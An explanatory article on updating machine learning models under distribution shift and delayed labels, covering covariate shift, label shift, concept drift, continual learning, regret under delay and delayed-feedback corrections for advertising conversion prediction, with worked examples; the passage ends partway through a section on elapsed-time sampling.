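# Updating machine learning models when data change and labels arrive late: continual learning, domain adaptation and their costs

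## Distribution shift, late labels and the ways to update a model

Supervised machine learning builds a model from examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph or a card payment, with the correct answer, called its label. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions on the examples come close to the labels. The operator then uses the model on inputs whose labels nobody knows yet.

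This works as long as new inputs and their answers resemble the old ones. In most commercial and medical uses, they eventually stop doing so. For example, shoppers change their habits, a hospital replaces its scanner, or fraudsters learn to evade a filter. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and it usually makes the model somewhat less accurate.

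The obvious repair is to retrain the model on newer data. This takes computing and staff time, and the model cannot learn the right answers from newer data until the labels arrive, which may take seconds for a click on an advertisement and a year for a loan default. Several research communities have worked on the problem in parallel. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013) already complained in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* that similar strategies had developed independently under different names, so the vocabulary needs some care.

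### How data change

Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of meeting that input together with that label, and it splits into factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y | x) describes the correct label for a given input, which a classifier tries to learn. The term p(y) describes how common each class is, and p(x | y) describes what the members of a class look like.

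Gama and colleagues use one example to illustrate the possible changes, a model that sorts a stream of property articles into relevant and irrelevant for one reader looking for a new home. This reader finds articles about ordinary dwellings relevant, but not articles about holiday homes.

Suppose the news site appoints a new editor and the writing style changes, but the reader still wants the same articles. Then p(x) has changed and p(y | x) has not, which is called *covariate shift*. The model may make mistakes on unfamiliar wording, but the old labels are all still correct.

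Suppose a housing crisis leads the site to publish more articles about dwellings and fewer about holiday homes, in the same style and for the same reader. Then p(y) has changed but p(x | y) has not, which is called *label shift*. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) cautions that p(y | x) can change as well. For example, suppose the phrase "sea view" occurs in 10% of dwelling articles, which are relevant to the reader, and 20% of holiday-home articles, which are not. When the two subjects are equally common, an article with that phrase is relevant with probability 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20), or one third. When dwellings make up 80% of the stream, the probability is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04), or two thirds, so the best prediction changes from irrelevant to relevant.

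Finally, the reader buys a house and starts planning a holiday. The articles arrive as before, but the right answer for each of them has reversed. This is *concept drift*, a change in p(y | x). Many authors use the term more loosely, and Gama and colleagues formally define it as any change in p(x, y), calling the narrow case "real" concept drift. The narrow sense is more useful for deciding how to update a model, because it identifies the changes that make old labels wrong.

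How much an operator can learn without labels also depends on the type of change. A new writing style is visible in the incoming articles, but when a reader's mind changes, the change may appear only in the labels. *Dive into Deep Learning*, an online textbook, gives an extreme example in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*. If every cat were suddenly called a "dog" and every dog a "cat", with the pictures unchanged, nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone. Learning a reliable classifier for the new distribution is impossible without some assumption that relates it to the old one.

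Even the two milder shifts, covariate shift and label shift, can be hard to tell apart. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), no amount of data can distinguish them without outside knowledge. The textbook's rule of thumb is to assume covariate shift if the input causes the label, and label shift if the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms.

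The pace of change also matters. Gama and colleagues distinguish four kinds. A change can be sudden, for example when a factory swaps a sensor for one with a different calibration, or incremental, as when the sensor slowly wears out. In a gradual change, old and new conditions alternate for a while, and in a recurring change, old conditions return, as in fashion. A single freak reading is an outlier, and adapting to it would be a mistake.

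### Labels that arrive late

A deployed model works in a loop. It makes a prediction, the true label arrives and shows whether the prediction was right, and the label is used to update the model. *Label delay* is the time between the prediction and the label. The literature on data streams also calls it verification latency, and Chip Huyen's course notes, *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), use "feedback loop length" for much the same thing.

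Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, define the delay of the k-th example as V = T(y_k) − T(x_k), where T is the moment at which each item becomes available. That quantity can behave in several ways:

- **Fixed.** Every label comes d steps after its input. At step t the learner sees the new inputs of step t and the labels for step t − d. Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, set up their problem this way. A forecast of tomorrow's demand is a natural instance.
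- **Random.** The delay varies from one example to the next, and the most one can know is its probability distribution. Oliveira, Paiva and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification*, treat this and the fixed case as two versions of one setting.
- **Partial.** Some labels never come, often because labelling is expensive and nobody pays for the rest. Partial labelling can occur with or without delay in the labels that do come. Where both occur, an operator looking at a missing label may not know whether it is late or lost.
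- **Infinite.** No labels come at all, or none after an initial batch. The operator then cannot check how accurate the model still is.

A medical example in Botos and colleagues illustrates the problem. Doctors collect data from patients every day after surgery, but need weeks of further checks to tell whether a case counts as "recovery" or "complication". By the time those labels exist and someone has trained a model on them, new patients may be following a trend that the training data do not contain. The database already holds the inputs from the intervening weeks, but without labels. Several of the later cases depend on whether these unlabelled inputs are useful.

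Slow training also makes a model lag behind the data. *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning* (Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stream of 350,000 tweets a minute and a method that needs ten minutes to train on one minute's worth. While it trains, about 3.1 million more tweets arrive, and the old model has to handle them all. In general, if one update takes k steps of the stream, the model changes only every k steps and skips k − 1 batches of training data each time. Labels in this setting arrive immediately, so the lag comes from computation. More hardware can shorten it, but can't shorten the wait for a label such as whether a patient has recovered. The two lags add up, so a model trained on labels d steps old, in a pipeline that takes T steps, is at least d + T steps out of date when it goes into service.

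### What an update costs

Four costs recur in every case that follows, and the first is getting labels. Some labels are produced by the task itself without extra work, while others take an expert's time, and both kinds can arrive late.

Of the resources a method uses, research papers have most often left out computation. If nobody counts the operations, a method that trains three copies of a model will tend to look better than one that trains a single copy. Ghunaim and colleagues therefore give the simpler method extra training steps until both use the same amount of computation. A *computing budget* generalizes this rule: it allows every method in a comparison the same fixed amount of computation per step.

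The third cost is stored data, and papers disagree about how much it matters. Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, give computing, privacy and storage as reasons why retraining on everything may be infeasible. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, argue against this kind of reasoning. They say that storage costs next to nothing compared with training, and that deleting the examples does not by itself protect privacy, since an attacker can sometimes reconstruct them from the model's weights. Both points seem right, but they do not help a hospital whose rules forbid it to send patient records elsewhere. Whether a model can be retrained on all the data therefore sometimes depends on permission, and seldom on the price of storage.

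Finally, an update does not take effect immediately. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) divides the delay into a training period and a deployment period, and the old model keeps serving predictions during both.

### The responses

**Leaving the model alone** uses none of the four, and the operator pays in mistakes instead. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, put the two kinds of payment on one scale. With fixed prices, the total over a period is

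c · R + e · N · (err₁ + err₂ + … + err_T)

where R is the number of retrainings, c the cost of each, N the number of predictions per time step, e the cost of one mistake and err_t the error rate at step t. The cost c includes staff time, data collection and the risk of a botched deployment as well as computing. If a retraining costs as much as 500 mistakes and the model makes 10,000 predictions a week, then cutting the error rate by one percentage point pays off after five weeks. A team that expects the gain to fade sooner should leave the model as it is. The awkward part is that the future error rates are unknown, and estimating them takes labels.

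**Retraining from scratch** means discarding the weights and training a new model on all the data collected so far, or on a recent window of it. Teams do this on a schedule, when the error rate passes a threshold, or when a statistical test detects drift. It needs labelled data from the new conditions, and training on the full dataset also requires access to all the old data. Of all the responses, it uses the most computing and takes effect most slowly. Researchers nonetheless treat joint training on all the data as the target for less demanding methods.

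**Buying labels** shortens the wait by paying people to label examples. *Active learning* chooses which examples to send, usually those the model is least certain about, so that a small budget goes further. This is harder when the data stream is changing. Gomes and colleagues report three conditions from earlier work: the method should spread the budget over time, look for change everywhere, not only near the current decision boundary, and keep the labelled sample representative enough to reveal drift. They also warn that a human expert may answer too slowly, and that the chosen examples may be out of date by the time the labels arrive. The team still needs a separate method to update the model.

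**Domain adaptation** fits a model trained on labelled *source* data to *target* data with few or no labels. It relies on assumptions like those above. Under covariate shift, the standard method is to train a second classifier to distinguish source from target inputs, then use its output to give more weight to source examples that resemble target ones. This method needs no target labels, but it fails for any input that could never have appeared in the source data.

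Under label shift, a team can estimate the new class frequencies with a little algebra. Suppose the property-news model, on old labelled data, flags 90% of relevant articles and wrongly flags 20% of irrelevant ones. If it now flags 62% of the stream, the share r of relevant articles satisfies 0.9r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.62, which gives r = 0.6, and the team can reweight the training data to match. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) treats the target inputs as known under covariate shift, whereas under label shift the target's class frequencies must be estimated. Both corrections need computing, unlabelled target data and usually the original source data. *Source-free adaptation* is for teams that no longer have the source data or are not allowed to use it.

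**Test-time adaptation** adjusts the deployed model using only the inputs it is currently processing. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), methods differ in what they change. Some alter only the normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, while others alter small add-on modules, the input itself or all the weights. Methods also differ in what they use in place of the missing label. A common choice is entropy, a measure of how undecided the model's output is, which the method tries to reduce. Another is the *pseudo-label*, the model's own prediction treated as if it were correct.

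Niu and colleagues distinguish test-time adaptation from methods that use more computation on an answer, such as sampling several answers and taking a vote, which leave the model unchanged. Test-time adaptation needs no labels and often no stored data, and it takes effect almost at once. However, it adds computation during prediction, when a user may be waiting. Because it receives no correct answers, it also cannot detect that the reader of property news has changed their mind.

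**Continual learning** keeps the existing weights and trains them a little further on each new batch of labelled data, so each update is quick and needs little computing. Ghunaim and colleagues sort the methods into three families. Replay stores some older examples and mixes them into each update. Regularisation stores no examples, but penalises changes to weights that mattered earlier, or changes that move the model's outputs away from those of the previous version. Parameter isolation reserves separate weights for separate tasks. All three are meant to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from earlier data.

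### Forgetting

When a neural network trains on new data alone, its accuracy on older data tends to fall, often steeply. This is called *forgetting*, and the usual measure is the drop from the model's best accuracy on an earlier task to its accuracy on that task at the end of training. *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem* (2026) attributes forgetting to old and new tasks sharing the same weights. Training on the new task changes those weights to reduce the new error, without accounting for the rise in the old error.

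Protecting old weights can make it harder for a model to learn from new data. A model needs stability to keep what it has learned and plasticity to learn more, and the two conflict because they depend on the same weights. According to *FIRE* (2026), a paper on resetting weights to restore that balance, too much stability makes a model rigid, and too much plasticity erases what it learned before. Long training can also reduce plasticity, so that a network becomes worse at learning anything new.

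Hess and colleagues argue that continual learning would not match training on all the data together even if the model forgot nothing. A model trained only on the first batch will learn whatever shortcut fits that batch. If a subtler feature would have worked for both batches, the model may never learn it, and preventing forgetting cannot preserve a feature that was never learned. Replay trains on old and new examples together, which by this argument gives it an advantage over methods that only protect weights.

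How much forgetting matters depends on the type of shift. After a covariate shift the old examples are still correct, so forgetting them only harms the model. After concept drift they may be wrong, and Oliveira and colleagues list discarding outdated concepts among the things a stream learner must do. For example, replaying last year's labels to the news filter would train it to keep recommending housing news to a reader who has since bought a house.

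### Measuring accuracy on a stream

A fixed test set goes stale along with the model, so research on streams mostly uses *online accuracy*, also called prequential accuracy. The model predicts each new batch first, and only afterwards may it train on that batch. After t predictions the score is the share that were right:

A_t = (1/t) · Σ 1[ŷ_i = y_i], summed over i = 1 to t

where 1[·] is 1 if the prediction ŷ_i matches the label and 0 if it does not. Every example thus tests the model before it trains the model, and no data go to waste.

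A plain running average hides a recent drop in accuracy. A model that gets 9,000 of its first 10,000 predictions right, and then only 500 of the next 1,000 because something has changed, still shows an online accuracy of 86%. Gomes and colleagues describe the usual remedies, which are to average over a sliding window or gradually reduce the weight of old predictions. Late labels also delay the measurement, because predictions can't be scored until their labels arrive, so the latest accuracy figure describes the model as it was one label delay earlier.

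Hammoud and colleagues raise the more basic objection that in many real streams neighbouring examples share a label, as when a tourist uploads ten photographs of the same landmark in a row. A classifier that ignores the picture and repeats the last label it saw can then score well, and so can a network that has merely overfitted to the past few minutes. They propose measuring near-future accuracy, which scores the model on examples far enough ahead that their labels are no longer correlated with the latest ones it has seen. A label delay has some of the same effect, since the last label the model has seen is already old. They also measure information retention, the accuracy of the final model on held-out examples from the whole stream, to detect a model that has kept up with recent data by forgetting everything else.

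## What a delay costs in theory: a worked example

When a quantity changes steadily, the error that a label delay adds is easy to calculate. Suppose a shop wants to estimate its customers' current average spending, which rises by v at every step. Each label is one customer's spending, which equals the average at the time plus random noise with variance σ². Labels arrive d steps late, and the shop estimates the current average as the mean of the w newest labels it has.

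The newest of these labels is d steps old and the oldest is d + w − 1 steps old, so their average age is d + (w − 1)/2. Since the quantity has risen by v at every step, the estimate is too low by v times that age. Averaging w independent labels also leaves noise with variance σ²/w. The expected squared error is the square of the systematic part plus the variance:

E(w) = v²(d + (w − 1)/2)² + σ²/w

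A longer window averages out more noise but uses older labels. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window length w, which satisfies v²(d + (w − 1)/2) = σ²/w².

With σ = 1 and v = 0.01, the average takes 100 steps to move by as much as the typical noise in one label. With no delay, the best window is about 27 labels and the squared error is about 0.054. With a delay of 50 steps, the best window is about 13 labels and the error is about 0.39, about seven times as large. Keeping the window at 27 labels would give an error of 0.43. The best window is shorter with a delay because the error from drift grows with the square of the labels' average age, so each extra step of age adds more error when the labels are already old.

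The shop would not normally know v. If labels are prompt, it can still choose a window using the procedure in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024). The procedure compares the average over each window with the averages over shorter ones, and treats any difference too large for noise to explain as drift. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of estimated drift and noise. Han, Huang and Wang prove that the result is close to the best possible. With late labels, the procedure would tune the window to the time of the newest label, so here it would use about 27 labels instead of 13.

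### The part that more labels cannot remove

Of the error of 0.39, v²d² = 0.25 comes from the delay alone. Suppose the shop collects 100 labels per step where it used to collect one, which cuts the noise variance per step to 0.01:

| Delay | Labels per step | Best window (steps) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 27 | 0.054 |
| 0 | 100 | 6 | 0.0023 |
| 50 | 1 | 13 | 0.39 |
| 50 | 100 | 1 | 0.26 |

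The extra labels reduce the error by a factor of more than 20 when there is no delay, but by only a third when there is one. With the delay, even an unlimited supply of labels would leave an error of 0.25. The formula does not include computing, and Botos and colleagues found in experiments that more computing alone does not overcome a label delay.

A better averaging method does not help either if the drift can change direction. Even if the shop knew exactly what the average was 50 steps ago, it could not tell whether the average has since risen or fallen by 0.5. Whatever number it guesses, the squared error is at least 0.25 in one of the two cases.

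To get below the floor, the shop needs information about the 50 missing steps. One source is a forecast, which relies on the trend continuing. If the drift is steady, the shop can fit a straight line through its last 200 labels and extend it to the present, which gives an expected squared error of about 0.04. But if the drift reversed just after the newest label, the extended line is wrong by a full unit and the squared error is about 1, compared with about 0.27 for the plain average of 13 labels.

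Many real changes also come to an end, and the effect of a delay then depends on how long it is relative to the change. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a study of data streams in which one class is rare, divides the length of the delay by the length of the change. It treats a ratio of 0.25 as safe, 1 as the boundary and 2 as unsafe, because at 2 the old concept has vanished before its labels arrive. For a change that takes 10,000 steps, these ratios correspond to delays of 2,500, 10,000 and 20,000 steps. If the change is instantaneous, all three delays are unsafe.

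### What unlabelled inputs can reveal

The other source of information is the inputs themselves, which arrive on time. Whether they help depends on the type of shift.

A team can detect covariate shift by comparing recent inputs with old ones. It can then start the reweighting described earlier at once, and has to wait for new labels only where the inputs are unlike any old ones.

**Label shift** is also visible, through the model's own predictions, by the same algebra as for the property news. If a diagnostic model flags 90% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, and this month it flags 27% of all patients, the share r who are sick is

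r = (0.27 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.10

The true prevalence is 10%, not 27%, and this can be calculated without waiting for diagnoses. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends the calculation to any number of classes. The method inverts the confusion matrix, a table of the model's error rates, to recover the class frequencies. It works even for an inaccurate model, provided that members of each class look the same as before, every class that now occurs also occurred in the training data, and the matrix is invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible if the model flags sick and healthy patients at different rates.

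A weak model makes the estimate noisy, because the calculation divides by the difference between the two rates, which is then small. With 1,000 patients and the rates above, the prevalence estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the model flagged 50% of the sick and 40% of the healthy, the standard error would be about 16 points, too large for the estimate to be useful. With the better model, the estimate can be more accurate than one based on delayed labels. If prevalence rises by a tenth of a point per day, labels that arrive 50 days late give a figure that is five points out of date.

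The condition that each class looks the same is the most likely to fail unnoticed. If a new scanner raised the false-alarm rate from 20% to 27% in a month when nobody was sick, the model would also flag 27% of patients, and the calculation would still give a prevalence of 10%.

**Concept drift** is in general invisible without labels, as with the swapped names of cats and dogs. In the smallest version of that swap, the input x is 0 or 1 with equal probability:

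- Before the drift, y = x.
- After the drift, y = 1 − x.

The inputs have the same distribution in both periods, but a model that was always right is now always wrong. Any statistic that a monitoring system computes from the inputs, including the model's predictions and confidence, also keeps the same distribution. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this by simulating pure concept drift in two domains, where none of the monitoring measures changed in any time window.

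Real concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) counts such mixed cases as detectable without labels. An alarm is evidence that something has changed, but it does not provide the new labels. To infer them from the inputs, a method has to assume some link between where the inputs lie and what their labels are.

### DT-GOL: provisional learning inside the gap

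Wang, You and colleagues (2026) make such an assumption in *DT-GOL*, namely that inputs close together tend to share a label. They try to adapt the model between a change and the arrival of the first labels from after it, a period they call the "blind adaptation zone".

The method first converts the features to a common scale and fills in missing values. It then links each recent example to its nearest neighbour in a denser region of the data, and passes labels along these links from labelled to unlabelled examples. The resulting pseudo-labels are probabilities, so a doubtful example has less influence than it would with a yes-or-no label.

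The method uses two models. The persistent one trains only on true labels, however late they arrive. At each step, a temporary copy of it takes one training step on the pseudo-labels from the gap, contributes to the current prediction, and is then deleted, so wrong pseudo-labels cannot accumulate in the persistent model.

On ten real datasets, removing the pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on average, and replacing the pair of learners with a single one lowered it by nearly four, so keeping pseudo-labels apart from true labels mattered more than having them. Wang, You and colleagues also measured accuracy inside the blind zone on a synthetic benchmark called SEA. DT-GOL averaged 63.9%, the same as OVFM, an older method not designed for late labels, though its largest drop was 13 points against OVFM's 21. The tie in average accuracy is not surprising, because in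 the standard version of SEA the threshold that separates the two classes changes but the inputs do not, so the unlabelled inputs give no information about the new rule.

### Regret under delay

Theorists usually study delay without assuming steady drift. They measure a learner by its *regret*, the total reward it loses over n predictions compared with the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) showed that the effect of delay on regret depends on how outcomes arise.

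Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses among a few options, and the outcomes of each option are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. All results for the same option are interchangeable, so a late result is as informative as a prompt one, and the learner only has to store results until it needs them. If delays are at most 50 steps, the learner chooses each inferior option at most about 50 extra times, whether it makes a thousand choices in total or a million.

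If the outcomes can follow any sequence at all, the results are no longer interchangeable and delay multiplies the regret. The paper's algorithm, BOLD, runs several copies of an ordinary learner and gives each prediction to a copy that is not waiting for a result. A constant delay of τ requires τ + 1 copies, each of which sees only a fraction of the data. If an ordinary learner has regret √n, the copies together have

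(τ + 1) · √(n / (τ + 1)) = √((τ + 1) n)

For 10,000 predictions and a delay of 50, the regret rises from 100 to about 714. Weinberger and Ordentlich proved in 2002 that this is the best possible when the learner eventually sees how every option would have done. When it sees only the result of its own choice, the delay increases regret less. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the best achievable regret is then of order √(nK) + √D, where K is the number of options and D is the sum of all delays, so the delay adds a separate term.

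In all these results the regret per prediction shrinks towards zero as n grows, whereas the shop's error never falls below 0.25. Both can be true because regret compares the learner with the best fixed strategy, which itself performs poorly when the right answer keeps changing.

*Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter measure, dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a strategy that may change over time. If P is the total distance that strategy moves over T steps and d̄ is the average delay, the paper's algorithm has regret of order at most √(d̄T(P + 1)), and no algorithm can improve on that order in the worst case. Under a steady drift of v per step, P = vT, so the regret per step is of order √(d̄v) and no longer shrinks with time. This result covers a much wider class of problems than the shop's squared error, so the size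 of the remaining regret differs, but it again depends on drift and delay together. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) obtains a similar bound without limiting the range of possible decisions. Its algorithm penalizes changes to its decisions more heavily when more results are outstanding, so it makes smaller changes when many are missing.

Despite drift and delay, a model can still meet a less ambitious goal, which is to output a set of possible answers that contains the right one 90% of the time. It widens the set after a miss and narrows it after a success. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) shows that, for any sequence of data, delay adds at most (d_max + 1)/T to the gap between the long-run miss rate and its target, where d_max is the longest delay and T is the number of steps. With a delay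 of 50 over 10,000 steps, that is about half a percentage point. The guarantee covers only the average, so misses may cluster just after a change, and a model that has become less accurate needs wider, less useful sets.

### When the delay itself is informative

Joulani and colleagues' result for unchanging distributions assumes that the length of a delay doesn't depend on the outcome, but it often does. If most surgical complications appear within a few weeks, a patient with no diagnosis after three months has probably recovered.

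Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, measures how much this helps. The setting is yes-or-no classification in which labels that take longer than a window W never reach the learner. Let q be the share of labels that arrive in time, and let s be the fraction of the uncertainty about a label that its absence removes. If every input has the same chance of getting its label in time, the effective coverage is

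η = q + (1 − q) · s

The VC dimension is a standard measure of how flexible a class of models is, and dividing it by η gives the Delay Complexity Dimension. Gaikwad proves that on some problems, every learner needs a number of examples proportional to the Delay Complexity Dimension divided by ε² to come within ε of the best model's error rate. If a missing label is uninformative, s = 0 and only the labels that arrive count. If a missing label reveals the answer, s = 1 and the delay requires no extra examples, even when few labels arrive. The fraction s can also be negative, because a missing label can leave the learner less certain than before when one class is rare.

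In a simulation, Gaikwad fixed q at one half and made positive and negative labels arrive at increasingly different speeds. The dimension fell from 42 to 24, and the number of examples needed to come within one percentage point of the best error rate fell from 3,200 to 1,600. Someone who only counted the labels that arrived would have predicted no change.

The theory assumes that the data do not drift, so it measures the cost of missing labels but not of outdated ones, and it has no counterpart to the shop's floor of v²d². Its method for reaching the predicted rate also requires knowing how the chance of each answer depends on whether a label has arrived. The simulation supplied the true delay rates, but how to estimate them reliably from incomplete data is an open question.

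Gaikwad also shows that waiting can reduce error when early labels are often wrong and become more reliable with time. For example, a customer who has not yet bought anything may still do so. In a second simulation with a fixed period for collecting data, using labels immediately produced an error rate 6.8 percentage points above the best possible. Waiting six time units removed almost all of that excess, but waiting longer made the error rise again because fewer examples had time to mature.

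## Predicting advertising conversions: labels that stay provisional for days

Many online advertisers pay only when an advertisement leads to a result, such as a purchase or a registration. The industry calls this result a *conversion*, and the share of clicks that end in one the *conversion rate*. Under such a contract the platform earns nothing from a click that leads nowhere, so it has to estimate the chance of a purchase before it chooses which advertisement to show. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, give the score that ranks advertisements in several popular kinds of automated bidding:

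score = P(click) · λ · P(purchase | click) · expected sales value

where λ is a bidding parameter. Because the factors multiply, a purchase probability that is 10% too low makes the score 10% too low, and the advertisement loses auctions it should have won.

The purchase probability also changes quickly. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that on the Chinese shopping app Taobao it drops steeply between midnight and 4 a.m. A model can learn a regular daily cycle if the hour is one of its inputs, but its earlier training data contain nothing about a promotion or campaign that started today. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Tejani and colleagues, 2019) reports that at Twitter even a five-minute delay in updating the model could do serious damage.

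Purchases, however, can come long after the click. *Display advertising* (2017) reports delays from a few milliseconds to months. In the Taobao data of Li, Zhang and colleagues, immediate purchases make up only about 40% of the final sales value. Purchases within a day make up more than 60%, and the share then grows slowly until the platform stops counting at seven days. Google's *Find out how long it takes for your customers to convert*, a help page for advertisers, allows for conversions up to 90 days after the click. It also explains that a recent campaign can look worse than it is because the account already shows all the spending but only some of the purchases.

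A customer who clicks an ad without buying may have lost interest or may still buy days later. Researchers call the second case a *fake negative* because its label in the training data is negative but will later become positive.

### Complete labels or fresh ones

A platform can wait until the labels are final and train on old data, or train immediately on labels that are partly wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 clicks lead to a purchase within 30 days, 60 of them on the first day. The platform has at least four ways to turn these clicks into training examples:

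| Procedure | Positives | Negatives | Share of positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait 30 days | 100 | 900 | 10.0% |
| Wait one day, ignore later purchases | 60 | 940 | 6.0% |
| Count every click as a negative at once, add a positive when a purchase comes | 100 | 1,000 | 9.1% |
| Wait one day, add later purchases as extra positives | 100 | 940 | 9.6% |

Only the first procedure gives the correct rate, but its newest examples are a month old. Bids based on a model trained with the second procedure would be 40% too low.

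In two experiments on Taobao data, models trained on fresh labels nonetheless had a higher AUC than models that waited for complete ones. AUC measures how often a model ranks a case that ends in a purchase above one that doesn't (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Li, Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on each purchase as it came in reached 0.8165, against 0.8055 for one trained daily on complete seven-day labels. Luo and colleagues compared such models with one that never updates (0.7223 for purchases) and an ideal one that knows every final label in advance (0.7556). Daily training on complete labels reached 0.7381, and a simple streaming method that added late purchases as they came reached 0.7437. These comparisons don't separate the effect of waiting for labels from that of updating only once a day. AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every probability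 would leave it unchanged but make every bid wrong. A platform that trains on fresh labels therefore still has to correct their bias.

### Modelling the delay

Olivier Chapelle, in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014), trains two models together. One gives the probability f that a click will ever lead to a purchase. The other gives the time a buyer takes, which Chapelle assumes to follow an exponential distribution with rate k. A purchase after d days then has probability density f · k · exp(−k d). A click that has produced nothing after t days has probability

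1 − f + f · exp(−k t)

because either the customer never buys (1 − f) or the customer buys later than t. Training adjusts f and k for each kind of click so as to make the observed record as probable as possible.

For example, let f be 0.1 and the average delay two days, so k = 0.5. After one day without a purchase, the probability that the customer will still buy is 0.061 / 0.961, or 6.3%. After a week it is 0.3%. A recent click without a purchase therefore carries little information, but it gradually becomes a reliable negative example. After training, the system discards the delay model and predicts with f alone.

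The exponential curve is a strong assumption. According to *Personalized Interpolation* (2025), models with such fixed shapes often fail to capture complex delay patterns. The method is also difficult to use in a system that trains continuously. The elapsed time t keeps changing for every open click, so the platform has to store regular snapshots of the same clicks. Ktena and colleagues rejected the method for live use partly for this reason.

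### Training at once and correcting later

Ktena and colleagues instead used the third procedure in the table. Every example enters training immediately as a negative, and if the customer responds later, the same example enters again as a positive. This avoids waiting for labels and storing undecided cases, but it distorts the proportions of positives and negatives in the training data.

Let p be the true probability of a response for some kind of example. For each example, the stream contains one negative and, on average, p positives, so 1 + p training examples in all. The proportions in the stream are therefore

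- positives: p / (1 + p)
- negatives: 1 / (1 + p)

whereas the true proportions are p and 1 − p. To undo the distortion, the training procedure multiplies each example's contribution to the loss by the true proportion divided by the observed one, a technique called importance weighting:

- positives: p ÷ [p / (1 + p)] = 1 + p
- negatives: (1 − p) ÷ [1 / (1 + p)] = (1 − p)(1 + p)

At p = 0.1, each positive has a weight of 1.1 and each negative a weight of 0.99. A thousand examples produce 100 positives with a total weight of 110 and 1,000 negatives with a total weight of 990. The weighted share of positives is 110 / 1,100 = 10%, which equals p.

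The model is meant to predict p, so the true value is unknown and the method substitutes the model's current prediction. The resulting error shrinks with training. If the model wrongly predicts 30%, the weights become 1.3 and 0.91, the weighted share of positives is 130 / 1,040 or 12.5%, and training lowers the prediction. Ktena and colleagues prove that the gradient always points towards the true p. It is zero only when the prediction equals the number of positives divided by the number of negatives, here 100 / 1,000 or 10%.

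They also tested a simpler variant that trains without weights and converts the model's output afterwards. If the model learns the distorted rate b, the true rate is p = b / (1 − b). For example, a learned rate of 0.0909 recovers the true rate of 0.0909 / 0.9091 = 0.1.

### Twitter's experiments in 2019

The Twitter team predicted clicks on video advertisements rather than purchases, so the delays ran from minutes to hours. The offline tests compared five loss functions by how much each improved on always predicting the average rate. On public purchase data from the advertising company Criteo, with a simple linear model, the ordinary loss and Chapelle's scored about the same, at 17.26% and 17.32%. On 668 million Twitter examples, with a neural network, the ordinary loss scored 7.81%, Chapelle's 12.11%, and the weighted and converted versions about 13.5% each.

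In a week-long live test, each method controlled 1% of traffic, with a new version of its model released every ten minutes. Revenue per thousand requests, indexed to 100 for the ordinary loss, was 155.10 for the weighted loss and 154.37 for the converted version. The click rate on paid advertisements rose by 23% with both.

A third method, the positive-unlabelled loss, had matched these two in the offline test of the neural network, and it reached 137 in the live test before it diverged within two days. When a click arrives late, this loss takes a step towards "positive" and reverses the step caused by the earlier fake negative. For a positive example, the loss is −log f + log(1 − f), which falls without limit as f approaches 1, so a flexible network can keep lowering it by making ever more extreme predictions. The loss had already been somewhat unstable offline. With the linear model on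 the Criteo data, it scored worst of the five and its results varied from run to run.

The 55% gain was measured against training with no correction, in a test that ignored advertisers' budgets. Those budgets normally limit how much extra revenue better predictions can bring. The figure shows how much uncorrected fake negatives cost Twitter in 2019, but it is a poor guide to what a platform could gain today by improving an existing correction.

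### Short waits and early signals

The next step was to combine a short wait with late corrections, as in the last row of the table. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling*, let the length of the wait depend on the product, since buyers think longer about expensive things. If a share u of purchases comes after the wait, the stream holds 1 + pu examples per click, and the same reasoning gives the weights

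- positives: 1 + pu
- negatives: (1 − p)(1 + pu) / (1 − p + pu)

With no wait, u = 1 and these are the Twitter weights. With p = 0.1 and u = 0.4, they are 1.04 and about 0.996, so the correction is smaller. Waiting also reduces the share of initial negatives that are wrong from 10% to 4%.

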